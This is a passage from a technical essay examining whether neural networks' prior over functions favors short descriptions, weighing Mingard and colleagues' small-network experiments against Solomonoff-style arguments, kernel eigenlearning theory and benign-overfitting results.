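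A larger spread makes outputs for similar inputs less alike, so it weakens any preference for functions that change little between similar inputs, as well as any preference for short descriptions. Since the two usually go together, the experiment can't be used to determine which of them explains generalization.

### Capping the complexity

Mingard and colleagues also tested the idea by explicitly excluding complex functions. They revealed 100 of the 128 outputs, which left 2^28 functions (about 270 million) that fit them, few enough to list. They then discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit and picked uniformly among the rest.

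When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learner usually could not fit the training data. It predicted best when the limit equaled the target's complexity, and its error grew roughly in proportion to any further increase in the limit. This matches the classical view that extra capacity leads to overfitting.

For the network with a spread of 1, however, Mingard and colleagues found that applying the same limits to the trained functions made little difference. Raising the limit above the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because the network almost never learned a complex function anyway. In 10,000 samples it produced no fitting function with a complexity above about 70. The network with a spread of 8 produced none below about 70, even though it had the same architecture and could express the same functions.

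### Predicting the trained network

If the prior explains these results, random, untrained weights and the target alone should be enough to predict what a trained network will compute. Mingard and colleagues tried to make this prediction using the fact that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, which is about one in 850 for 64 examples and a 10% error rate.

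They grouped the functions by complexity and, for each level, took the five functions they could find with the lowest error. The prediction is then

P(K | S) proportional to P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m over those five functions.

The first factor depends only on the network, and the second only on the target and the amount of data. The predicted distributions of function complexity matched the main features of those observed in 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training set sizes and at both spreads. The predictions also reproduced the shift toward complex functions at a spread of 8. Using one or 50 functions per level instead of five made little difference.

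Mingard and colleagues guessed that they could use only the best few functions, and this worked, but they do not derive it. The prediction is still a demanding test of the prior, because P(K) comes entirely from untrained networks. It works only to the extent that gradient descent finds fitting functions with roughly the probabilities the posterior assigns them.

### What can be measured on images

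Researchers can't list an image network's outputs for every possible photograph, so they have to restrict the inputs and use a different complexity measure, usually the critical sample ratio. This is the share of test images that have a nearby point that the network labels differently. A network with a high ratio has class boundaries close to many of those images.

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 sets of weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each set labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. No labeling would ever repeat, so they couldn't estimate probabilities by counting repeats. Instead, they calculated each labeling's probability with a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with random weights. The more probable labelings had lower critical sample ratios.

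Mingard and colleagues also varied the strength of the preference on image tasks. They trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose as they increased the spread or added layers. In untrained ten-layer networks, raising the spread from 1 to 2 shifted the random functions toward higher critical sample ratios. When they randomized 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, the networks with a stronger preference lost part of their advantage, as they had on complex seven-input targets.

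The resemblance to the small network is encouraging, but the critical sample ratio is a fraction between 0 and 1, not a length in bits. Nobody has counted how many labelings exist at each value of the ratio, so we don't know how fast that number grows, which the prior would have to offset, and we can't estimate a. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that these systems are too big for them to calculate the likelihoods directly, and they argue from the similarity to the small network instead.

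A different calculation by Valle Pérez and colleagues avoids complexity measures altogether. They used the Gaussian process to estimate P(S), the chance that random weights reproduce all the training labels, for 10,000 images sorted into two groups. For a network sampled from the posterior, the expected error on new images is, with high probability, at most about

1 − P(S)^(1/m),

where m is the number of training images. (The full bound includes a small correction.) If the prior treated all labelings equally, each yes/no label would cost one bit and the bound would be 50%, which is useless.

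The convolutional network had an error bound of 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, while its true error rates were 2.3% and 32.0%. The MNIST bound implies about 0.2 bits per label, so random weights reproduce all 10,000 labels with a probability of about 2^-2,000, compared with 2^-10,000 if all labelings were equally likely. The CIFAR-10 bound implies about 0.96 bits per label, which is hundreds of bits less than uniform in total but only about 4% less per label. So the measured preference accounts for most of the network's success on handwritten digits, but on photographs it guarantees little better than guessing. These measurements are far from a complete account of even a modest image classifier, though a loose bound doesn't show that the preference fails to explain the rest. The bit counts also depend on the chosen weight spread and on approximations in the calculation.

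### The objection to seven inputs

One referee of the 2025 article rejected the whole approach in a report published in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The referee called a network with seven yes/no inputs and layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic", considered the image results too preliminary, and thought an honest title would have asked only whether such a network has a built-in Occam's razor.

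Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, which reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down. They wanted to explain why a network that could overfit doesn't, and that problem already arises in their small network, where 2^64 functions fit 64 examples. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave very similar results. In a later round they added a network with 128 yes/no inputs. With ordinary settings it generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones, and with a slightly larger weight spread it did not generalize at all.

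The referee did not change their position. Another referee liked the simplified setting because it is tractable and can be controlled precisely. A third asked what the work added to the existing theory of very wide networks, and recommended publication after a revision.

The reply argues convincingly that a small network can exhibit the puzzle. The added experiment is also more informative than the exchange suggests. In the toy model, *a* can fall below 1 by at most about the fraction of possible inputs in the training set. With 128 input variables that fraction is practically zero, so even a slight weakening of the bias should ruin generalization, and it did. But this is indirect evidence about the prior. P(K) can't be measured at that size, because a function of 128 yes/no variables has 2^128 outputs, far too many to write down and compress. The claim of *exact* cancellation still depends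 on functions with at most seven input variables, and the referee is right that this is a narrow basis for a claim about deep networks in general.

### A complexity measure that comes from the network

Lempel-Ziv complexity has no special connection to neural networks, so it is hard to tell whether a rare simple function is a real exception or just one whose complexity is measured poorly. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies networks whose architecture supplies the measure. Their weights take only discrete values, and each network corresponds to exactly one logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which joins conditions into groups with AND and then joins the groups with OR. For example, "the last two inputs are equal" becomes "(both are 1) OR (both are 0)".

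The complexity of a function is then the length of its shortest formula of this kind. Mingard shows that the prior exponentially favors functions with short formulas, and that networks can learn those functions but not the ones whose shortest formulas are long. The shortest formula also corresponds to the smallest weights that can compute the function. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore also penalizes long formulas. In this network, it strengthened the preference already present in the random weights and improved generalization significantly.

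This measure can differ sharply from others. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is even, has a very short computer program. In disjunctive normal form, parity of seven inputs needs 64 groups of seven conditions each, because no two of the input strings that give a 1 can share a group. A network with a strong preference for short formulas would therefore be biased against parity, even though its program is short. In the earlier experiments with five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on 16 examples predicted parity on the remaining inputs worse than chance.

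Mingard's thesis assigns a = 1 to ordinary networks on yes/no inputs in the regime with small weight spreads, and a < 1 in the chaotic regime. It also reports that the priors of a range of architectures and datasets follow Zipf's law, and proves that efficient learning requires a prior of this form. Neither that theorem nor a rank plot is enough by itself to establish a preference for short descriptions.

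## Does good generalization prove that the prior is exponential in description length?

No, good generalization shows only that the prior gives enough probability to functions close to the one that produced the data. An exponential preference for short descriptions is one way to do that, but other priors do it just as well without ranking functions by description length. Evidence for an exponential preference therefore has to come from measuring the prior itself. The description language also has to be chosen independently of the network, because every prior is exponential in description length for some language.

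### How much probability is enough

As in the analysis of guess and check, a function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability below e^(−εm). Averaged over draws of the examples, the total prior probability of such functions that fit is therefore also below e^(−εm), however many there are. If P(S), the prior probability of all functions that fit, is much larger than this, nearly all of the posterior is on functions with an error rate of at most ε.

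The network doesn't have to be able to compute the target exactly. A function that differs from the target on far fewer than one input in m will usually fit all m examples, so it also counts toward P(S). With 1,000 examples and a tolerated error rate of 10%, it is enough if such functions together hold well over e^(−100), or about 2^(−144), of the prior. The argument doesn't involve description length.

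### What a record of good predictions reveals

There is also an exact relation between predictions and the prior. Suppose a learner predicts the labels one at a time, using the posterior given the labels it has already seen. The probability it gives to the correct next label is P(S_t)/P(S_(t−1)), the share of the remaining prior probability that also fits the new label. Its log loss on that label is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a coin flip costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs many bits. When we add up the losses, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

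total loss = −log2 P(S_m).

*Solomonoff induction* gives the same identity for predictors of binary sequences in general.

In the seven-input problem, the total loss over all 128 outputs equals −log₂ of the target's prior probability. The uniform learner loses 128 bits, one for each output. In the toy model with a = 1, the total loss on a 20-bit target is 27 bits. If we drew a new network from the posterior before each label, we would expect fewer than 19 mistakes over the 128 outputs.

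A perfect record of how well the learner predicted one target would therefore give us the 128 values of P(S_t), and the prior in this problem consists of 2^128 probabilities. Two priors with the same 128 values predict this target equally well, even if they distribute the rest of their probability in completely different ways. The 0.2 bits per label that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated for handwritten digits is likewise a statement about P(S) for those 10,000 labels. (The identity holds for a learner that uses the posterior. If gradient descent adds preferences of its own, good predictions tell us even less about the prior.)

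### A prior that ignores description length

A prior can generalize well without favoring short descriptions. One example starts with 1,024 seven-input functions, each generated by tossing a coin for every output. Almost certainly, none of them has a description much shorter than 128 bits. These functions share half of the prior probability equally, and the other half is spread evenly over all 2^128 seven-input functions. Each of the 1,024 functions then has a probability of about 2^(−11), and every other function has a probability of 2^(−129).

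Now suppose the target is in the family. After 20 examples, only about one function in a million still fits, so the evenly spread half has shrunk to 2^(−21). The target still has 2^(−11), about a thousand times as much, and probably no other member of the family still fits. A function drawn from the posterior is the target with probability about 99.8%, even though the target is as complex as a function of this size can be.

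The same learner can fit random labels. If we train it on 64 of them, almost certainly no member of the family fits, but 2^64 functions in the evenly spread half of the prior do. The learner therefore matches all 64 labels and does no better than chance on the remaining inputs, as Zhang and colleagues found with image networks. Outside the family, though, the prior gives "copy the seventh input" the same probability as any particular function whose outputs were set by coin tosses.

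Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small class of only complex functions has the same guarantees as a small class of simple ones. They quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. An engineer who picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples can be more than 99% sure that the winner's error rate on new data is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured one. The calculation gives every model the same prior probability of 10^(−8), however complex it is.

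The example's weakness is that someone has to put the target in the family beforehand. Real architectures learn many different targets, so a short list of arbitrary functions can't explain their generalization. But the family can be much larger. Suppose half of the prior is spread evenly over all functions with descriptions of up to 40 bits. The toy model has about 2^41 of these, so each has a prior probability of about 2^-42. After 64 examples, the chance that the learner picks an unrelated function instead of the target is about one in 4 million. This learner generalizes on every target of up to 40 bits, yet it gives a 10-bit function no advantage over a 40-bit one. An exponential prior with a = 1 would favor the 10-bit function by a factor of about a billion.

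Tests on simple targets with very little data could distinguish these two priors. After 20 examples of a 10-bit target, the exponential prior gives the target a posterior probability of nearly 90%, while the flat-topped prior gives it about one in 4 million. This difference would show up in how the required number of examples grows with the target's complexity, but not in good performance at a single training set size. Mingard and colleagues saw error rise steadily as targets became more complex, which is some evidence for a graded preference for simplicity.

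### Every prior is exponential in its own code

A harder problem for the claim is that it may be true by definition. Given any probability distribution, we can construct a code in which an item of probability P has a description of about −log2 P bits. In that code the distribution is exponential in description length, with a = 1. For the prior with the coin-toss family, the code starts with one bit that indicates whether the function comes from the family. Ten more bits identify a member of the family, and 128 more identify any other function. The descriptions are therefore 11 and 129 bits long, which matches the probabilities of 2^(−11) and 2^(−129). Even the uniform prior is exponential in this sense, with 128 bits for every function.

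Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, calls this "trivial simplicity". If half of a town's inhabitants are men and every inhabitant is equally likely to be the murderer, then "the murderer is a man" has a probability of 50%. We could call it a one-bit hypothesis, but that only restates the probability. Occam's razor is a substantive claim because it uses a separate notion of simplicity and says that hypotheses that are simpler in that sense are more probable.

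Carlsmith has the same worry about the Levin bound, the theorem behind the upper bound that Dingle and colleagues derived. The proof uses a Huffman code, which gives probable items short codewords. A program can produce a function f from a description of the network and its weight distribution, followed by f's codeword of about −log2 P(f) bits. If the description takes c bits, then K(f) is at most about −log2 P(f) + c, which we can rearrange as

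P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Carlsmith points out that this seems to work for any distribution over the weights, so it appears to be little evidence about the one networks actually have. Carlsmith adds that Mingard considers the result non-trivial, and leaves the question open.

The answer depends on c. A program that describes the prior with the coin-toss family has to list the family, which takes more than 120,000 bits. With c that large, the bound excludes nothing for functions that never need much more than 128 bits. A network has a much shorter description. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image model close to the best of its time that fits in 280 characters of code, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, not counting the software library it relies on. If c is a few thousand bits, the bound still implies that the network can't strongly favor an arbitrary incompressible function with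 a million outputs, but it is useless for functions with 128 outputs.

We could make c small by treating the network as part of the description language. But then a function counts as simple if it is easy to describe to someone who already knows what the network tends to produce, and Carlsmith's objection applies in full.

### What an independent measure adds

The Lempel-Ziv measurements avoid this circularity. The compression algorithm contains no information about neural networks, so the functions that a network produces most often could have been complex by that measure, but they turned out to be simple. Carlsmith considers this finding "more substantive and interesting" than the bound.

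The result is also different for some networks. With a large weight spread, the tanh network still has its own code in which a = 1, but its preference for simplicity, as measured by Lempel-Ziv, is much weaker. Teney (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, reports that the preference for simplicity depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which let signals skip layers) and layer normalization (which rescales them), and that one can build architectures biased toward any level of complexity. If networks preferred simplicity by definition, changing their components could not remove the preference.

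Other work proves connections between networks and independent measures of complexity. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), choosing the smallest weights that perform the task already amounts to a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. The paper also cites a proof by Jacot (2025) that relates the size of a network's weights to the size of a logical circuit. These results concern the smallest weights that can compute a function, whereas the prior depends on how much of the weight space computes it. The results therefore support the connection with simplicity but don't give a value for *a*.

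Using an independent measure of complexity keeps the claim from being trivial, but the finding still depends on the measure. An experiment can show that a particular network's prior is exponential in Lempel-Ziv complexity, but the broader claim that it is exponential in description length is incomplete without a specified description language.

### Is there a theorem about simple functions?

Even if a network is biased toward simple functions, we still need a reason why this bias helps it generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the usual explanation doesn't give one. They know of guarantees for small classes of functions, but of none for simple individual functions. In the usual explanation, researchers find a preference among the functions that fit the data, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and conclude that it must be good for generalization. The classical guarantee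 for small classes holds whether or not the world is simple, while this newer explanation depends on an assumption about the world. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' view, the word "simplicity" makes that assumption look like an established principle.

The family of curves sin(αx) illustrates the difference between simple functions and a simple class. Each curve is fully described by one number, α, so the family looks simple. But it has infinite capacity, so the classical guarantee doesn't apply to it.

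*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* presents what looks like the missing theorem. For any prior P fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in a countable set satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where n is the number of training examples. If we choose P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), the guarantee depends on the description length of the individual function. K can't be computed, but the size of a compressed file containing the trained network gives an upper limit. For 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a guaranteed gap of at most 26 percentage points. At 1,000 bits, the gap is at most 8 points.

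Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this type are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. They are right about where the guarantee comes from, because the proof uses only the fact that at most 2^(C+1) functions can have files of up to C bits. A different file format, also fixed in advance, would give the same guarantee for a different set of functions. The theorem is therefore about small classes of functions, and the file format determines which functions belong to them.

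The bound is still more useful than this reply suggests. An engineer who compresses a well-fitting network to 1,000 bits knows that it will generalize, assuming only that new data come from the same source and nothing about how simple the world is. The bound doesn't explain why such a compressible network fitted the data or why training found it.

A tight bound also provides no evidence about the network's own prior. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that the P in the formula need not be the prior the learner uses, so an analyst can calculate a tight bound with 2^(−K) for a network whose random weights follow a different distribution.

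### Do networks and real data share a preference?

Goldblum and colleagues try to provide evidence for the missing assumption. They argue that real datasets tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward low complexity, even outside the domains they were designed for.

For the data, they used trained networks as compressors. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, so a suitable code can store the true labels in about as many bits as the classifier's total log loss. Adding the size of the compressed classifier gives an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. For most of the tabular datasets they tested, and for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, this total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to write out the labels directly. Random labels almost never compress that well, so these labelings are not typical random ones.

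Goldblum and colleagues tested networks outside their usual domain by turning tables of data, such as ad clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. Neighboring pixels in these images have no meaningful relationship. Small convolutional networks, which are designed to exploit such relationships in photographs, still predicted the labels well, and bounds based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of this performance. This is good evidence that useful compressibility isn't specific to photographs, but it concerns trained networks and doesn't measure how random weights distribute probability.

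Their experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, does start from random weights. They had untrained copies generate binary sequences of ten symbols, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. For example, 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simpler sequences were exponentially more probable, and the preference was stronger in trained copies. The experiment directly measures a preference before training, but only a narrow one, because a network that tends to repeat itself would give the same result even if it had no preference for other regularities.

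Goldblum and colleagues used a richer language for the larger model GPT-3, generating number sequences from short formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially, on average, with the length of the shortest formula for it. They describe this as close to the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical ideal that weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its program. However, GPT-3 had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so the result describes a trained model. An exponential fall is also compatible with any a above zero.

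Mingard and colleagues also draw a comparison with Solomonoff's theory, and suggest that its optimality results might help explain why networks generalize. *Solomonoff induction* gives reasons to doubt this. The theory's central result is that a weighted mixture of predictors never loses more than −log2 w bits compared with a member of weight w. The proof works for any positive weights, whether or not they favor short programs. Solomonoff's predictor is universal because it includes every computable hypothesis, and no learner that runs on a real computer can keep that property. With a suitable choice of programming language, any computable learner, even a bad one, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, so calling a neural network an approximation doesn't explain why it predicts better than other learners.

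The same paper accepts that a match between a network's prior, a popular compression algorithm and real data is interesting and possibly significant, and treats it as a starting point for finding out which kinds of data the prior suits. That more limited claim survives the objections. The experiments on tabular data make it unlikely that networks favor a narrow set of functions suited only to photographs. The functions they favor must include solutions to many unrelated problems, and ordinary compressors can detect some of what those solutions have in common. A prior that treats all sufficiently simple functions alike would also favor such solutions, so the case for a prior that falls exponentially with description length still rests on the counts from very small networks.

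## Could a weaker, polynomial preference be enough?

A polynomial preference can be enough in the theory of very wide networks, though that theory doesn't measure simplicity by description length. These networks learn a function as a sum of fixed patterns. Even if their preference for a pattern falls only as a power of its rank, their predictions can still improve steadily with more data. But the resulting preference among functions isn't weak, since it can penalize a function with a very short description far more than a prior of 2^(-K) does, where K is the description length.

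### Learning with fixed patterns

In the limit of infinite width, a network that starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by gradient descent on squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression. A kernel is a formula k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and the network's architecture determines its kernel. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with coefficients that make the sum reproduce every training label.

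Every kernel has a list of patterns, called eigenfunctions, and each pattern has a number called its eigenvalue. If the inputs are points on a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the patterns are waves that go up and down once around the circle, twice, three times and so on. We can build any function by adding the patterns in the right amounts c_1, c_2, c_3 and so on. Many combinations fit the training data, and kernel regression selects the one with the smallest squared norm,

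c_1²/λ_1 + c_2²/λ_2 + c_3²/λ_3 + …,

where λ_i is the eigenvalue of pattern i. A small eigenvalue makes a pattern expensive, so the learner uses little of it if cheaper patterns fit the data.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe this as a competition for a limited supply of "learnability". The learnability of a pattern is the share of it that the learner recovers, on average, when that pattern is the target. It lies between 0 and 1. Simon and colleagues proved that if the learner fits its m training examples exactly, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to exactly m. Raising one eigenvalue therefore makes that pattern easier to learn and can only make the others harder. To a good approximation, the learnability of pattern i is

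L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ),

where κ is whatever number makes the sum equal m.

The seven-input problem has 128 patterns, so with 64 examples their average learnability is one half, whatever the kernel.

### Two power laws

Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², so that pattern 100's eigenvalue is one ten-thousandth of pattern 1's. The table shows the resulting learnabilities.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Learnability with 100 examples | Learnability with 1,000 examples |
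|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 29% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.4% | 29% |

The learner acquires the patterns roughly in order, and ten times as many examples take it ten times as far down the list. How well it predicts depends on where the target's power is, meaning how large c_i² is for each pattern. According to Simon and colleagues, the average squared error on new examples is about

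m / (m − Σ L_i²) × ( Σ (1 − L_i)² c_i² + σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of any random noise in the labels. If there is no noise and the target's power also falls as 1/i², the formula gives an error of about 1.5% of the target's total power with 100 examples and 0.15% with 1,000.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, give the general rule for noise-free labels. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(-α) and the target's power falls as i^(-β), the error of a learner that fits the data exactly falls as

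m^(−min(β − 1, 2α)).

In the example both exponents are 2, so the error falls as 1/m. If the target's power fell only as i^(-1.2), the error would fall as m^(-0.2), and halving it would take 32 times as much data. In both cases β − 1 is the smaller of the two numbers, so eigenvalues that fell faster would not improve the rate. The preference has to put the patterns in an order that suits the target, but beyond a certain point, making it steeper does little to reduce the error faster.

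### Tests on digits and photographs

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, call the match between the order of the patterns and the target "task-model alignment". They measure it by the share of the target's power in the leading patterns. To test the idea, they used the kernel of a two-layer network to compare two tasks with handwritten digits, telling zeros from ones and telling eights from nines. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the leading patterns held more of the target's power for zeros and ones. The error on that task fell faster, as the theory predicted. They also found similar eigenvalues but different alignment when they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 using a different kernel.

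The theory also predicts the behavior of trained networks of finite width. On 8,000 MNIST images, Bordelon and colleagues found close agreement between their formula, kernel regression and an actual network. Simon and colleagues tested networks with layers of 500 units, and in one experiment the predictions remained good at a width of 20. But Canatar and colleagues found that the agreement breaks down once the training set is large enough for the network's finite size to matter. Apart from the conservation law for learnability, the formulas rely on approximations from statistical physics that aren't fully rigorous.

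Still, these results offer a serious alternative to an explanation based on description length. Kernels can memorize random labels, as networks can, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that kernels also reach low error on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Labels often contain mistakes, and a learner that fits every label fits the mistakes too. Sometimes it still predicts well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows when this happens for learners that choose the smallest-norm solution.

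The condition concerns the eigenvalues that remain after the leading ones. Their effective rank is their sum divided by the largest, and it roughly counts the patterns that share the remaining weight. If it is much larger than the number of examples, the learner can fit the noise with tiny amounts of very many patterns, which add up to narrow spikes at the training points and nearly cancel everywhere else. The effective rank of the whole list must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the learner would fail to learn the target. For a fixed infinite list, the eigenvalues meet both requirements only if they decline very slowly, at a rate within a narrow range.

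In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) calculated the effect of faster declines. The table gives the test error, with unlimited data, of a learner that fits every noisy label. The lowest possible error is σ², because the test labels are noisy too.

| Type of overfitting | Test error with unlimited data | Eigenvalues that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | 1/(i (log i)^α), with α above 1 |
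| Tempered | ασ² | i^(-α), with α above 1 |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | i^(−log i) or any faster decline |

Overfitting is tempered when the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law, 1/i^α. With α = 2, fitting the noise doubles the error. The kernel of a fully connected ReLU network has α = 1 + 1/d for inputs that vary in d dimensions, so with ten dimensions the error is only 10% above the minimum. Overfitting is catastrophic with the widely used Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power.

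A steeper preference therefore makes predictions worse here, whereas the stronger preference improved them in the experiments on seven inputs. The reason is the first factor in the error formula, m/(m − Σ L_i²), which multiplies the noise and becomes very large when nearly all of the learnability is in the first m patterns. The learner then has to fit the noise with patterns that extend across the whole input space, which distorts its predictions everywhere. This harm could not appear in the seven-input experiments because their labels had no noise.

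Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in real networks. They trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Once the networks had fitted all the labels, their test error rose with the share of labels flipped, and more data did not remove the effect. When they stopped training early, before a network had fitted the noise, overfitting was close to benign. But tempered overfitting doesn't favor the kernel account over the description-length account, because a learner that always picks the shortest program consistent with noisy data overfits in much the same way.

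*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extended the theory to learners that minimize norms other than the usual one and to data that don't follow a bell curve. It shows that benign overfitting can occur with other norms too, and that whether fitting noise is harmless can depend on the shape of the data's distribution as well as on the eigenvalues.

### A squared norm is not a description length

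The power law in kernel theory describes the eigenvalues, and the corresponding prior over functions is exponential. Kernel theory therefore doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, in which a prior that was polynomial in description length was far too weak.

An infinitely wide network with random weights draws the amount c_i of each pattern from a bell curve with variance λ_i. (The kernel for random weights differs somewhat from the kernel for training all the layers, but the reasoning is the same.) Multiplying the bell curves together gives a function a probability density proportional to

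e^(−½ × squared norm).

With eigenvalues of 1/i², a function made of one unit of pattern i has a squared norm of i². For pattern 1,000 this is a million, and the function's density is about 2^(-721,000) times that of one unit of pattern 1. But the descriptions of the two functions differ only in the pattern's number, and writing 1,000 takes ten binary digits, so a prior of 2^(-K) would make the pattern 1,000 function only about a thousand times less probable than the pattern 1 function.

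Conversely, a mixture that takes many bits to describe can have a relatively high density. A random mixture of the first 20 patterns, with coefficients typical of the prior, has a squared norm of about 20. Its density is only about 14 bits below the maximum, but writing down its 20 coefficients with ten binary digits each takes 200 bits.

These figures compare densities for functions with numerical outputs. If only the sign of each output matters, as in the seven-input problem, many numerical functions correspond to the same yes/no function, so the ratios change. The two measures would still differ in which functions count as simple.

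Parity is a striking example, because its program is short for any number of inputs. Simon and colleagues proved that every kernel of a fully connected network finds it hard. They code each of d inputs as −1 or +1. The patterns are then the parities of all the possible subsets of the inputs, and the eigenvalue depends only on the size of the subset. If d is odd, the parity of all d inputs is the least learnable of the 2^(d−1) parities that involve an odd number of inputs. Since the learnabilities add up to at most m, its own learnability is at most m/2^(d−1), and the average squared error is at least

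(1 − m/2^(d−1))².

For 21 inputs and 1,000 examples, the error is at least 99.8% of what the learner would get by always answering zero. Reducing it to 25% takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. A learner that preferred short programs would need only somewhat more examples than there are bits in parity's program, perhaps a few hundred. (The bound gives no information about seven inputs and 64 examples, because 2^6 is 64.)

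Ordinary networks resemble kernels in this respect, since the five-input network also failed on parity. It also failed to learn whether the last two inputs are equal, which depends on the parity of those two inputs, whereas the function it could learn just copies one input. Kernels typically give larger eigenvalues to patterns that involve fewer inputs, so this apparent exception to a preference for short descriptions may simply follow from the kernel's ordering of patterns.

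Simon and colleagues suggest that kernels could provide a test problem for AI safety, in which a learner must choose between a desired function and an undesirable but "simpler" one. Their parity result implies that the choice would depend on how the kernel orders functions and could differ from a prediction based on program length.

### Does kernel theory already answer the question?

A weaker, polynomial preference might be enough, according to the referee who asked what the 2025 article by Mingard and colleagues added to the theory of very wide networks. In the *Peer Review File*, the referee wrote that the first-order question of generalization is "relatively well understood" for infinitely wide networks, because all the results about kernels apply to them, and cited Canatar and colleagues.

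Mingard and colleagues replied that kernel theory can be used to calculate the error but doesn't explain why a network and a task are so often aligned. Someone who knows the target can check for alignment by seeing whether a few leading patterns are enough to describe it. In their view, explaining this alignment requires considering all the functions the network could have learned but didn't, as their argument from the cancellation at *a* = 1 does. They added that they had looked for a similar explanation for functions with continuous outputs but had not yet found one.

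The reply is right that kernel theory has a gap. Simon and colleagues call the error formula the "omniscient risk estimator" because computing it requires full knowledge of the target and the data distribution. But a preference for short descriptions leaves a similar gap, since it doesn't explain why the functions people want networks to learn have short descriptions. Kernel theory has also given accurate numerical predictions for real images, whereas nobody has measured *a* for an image network.

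Both accounts can be true of the same network. The infinitely wide networks for which Mingard and colleagues found similar results on seven inputs, for example, are defined by a kernel. The kernel account can also describe the effect of the weight spread. When the spread is so large that the outputs for different inputs are independent, the similarity between any two different inputs is zero and all 128 eigenvalues are equal, which is the kernel version of *a* = 0. Every pattern then has a learnability of one half with 64 examples, and the learner predicts zero, halfway between the two labels, for every input it hasn't seen.

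A fixed kernel does not fully describe an ordinary network, because the network's patterns change during training. Mingard and colleagues report that many networks end up using only about as many patterns in their last layer as there are classes, and that these networks typically generalize somewhat better than those with fixed patterns. They regard this as a second-order improvement, because networks with fixed patterns also generalize reasonably well. They agree with the referee that an infinitely wide network with fixed patterns already shows how a learner that can fit anything may still predict well.

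### When the usual preference is a poor fit

If good predictions depend on alignment, the preference built into ordinary networks should suit some tasks better than others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. An outer training loop adjusted the curve's shape to improve accuracy on held-out data, while an inner loop trained the network's weights in the usual way. They measured a function's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

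For classifying images, the usual preference for simple functions was close to the best the search found. Starting from ReLU, the search produced a smoother activation function much like one engineers already use, with little or no gain in accuracy. But when the network had to predict the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

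Teney and colleagues also tested 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, although the best level of complexity varied across datasets. In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label during training. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so it did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with a different activation function relied more on the photograph.

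The largest differences were on arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, where the sum returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number such as 27. On one such task, a network with a learned activation function reached good predictions about ten times faster. A single activation function learned for 22 arithmetic tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

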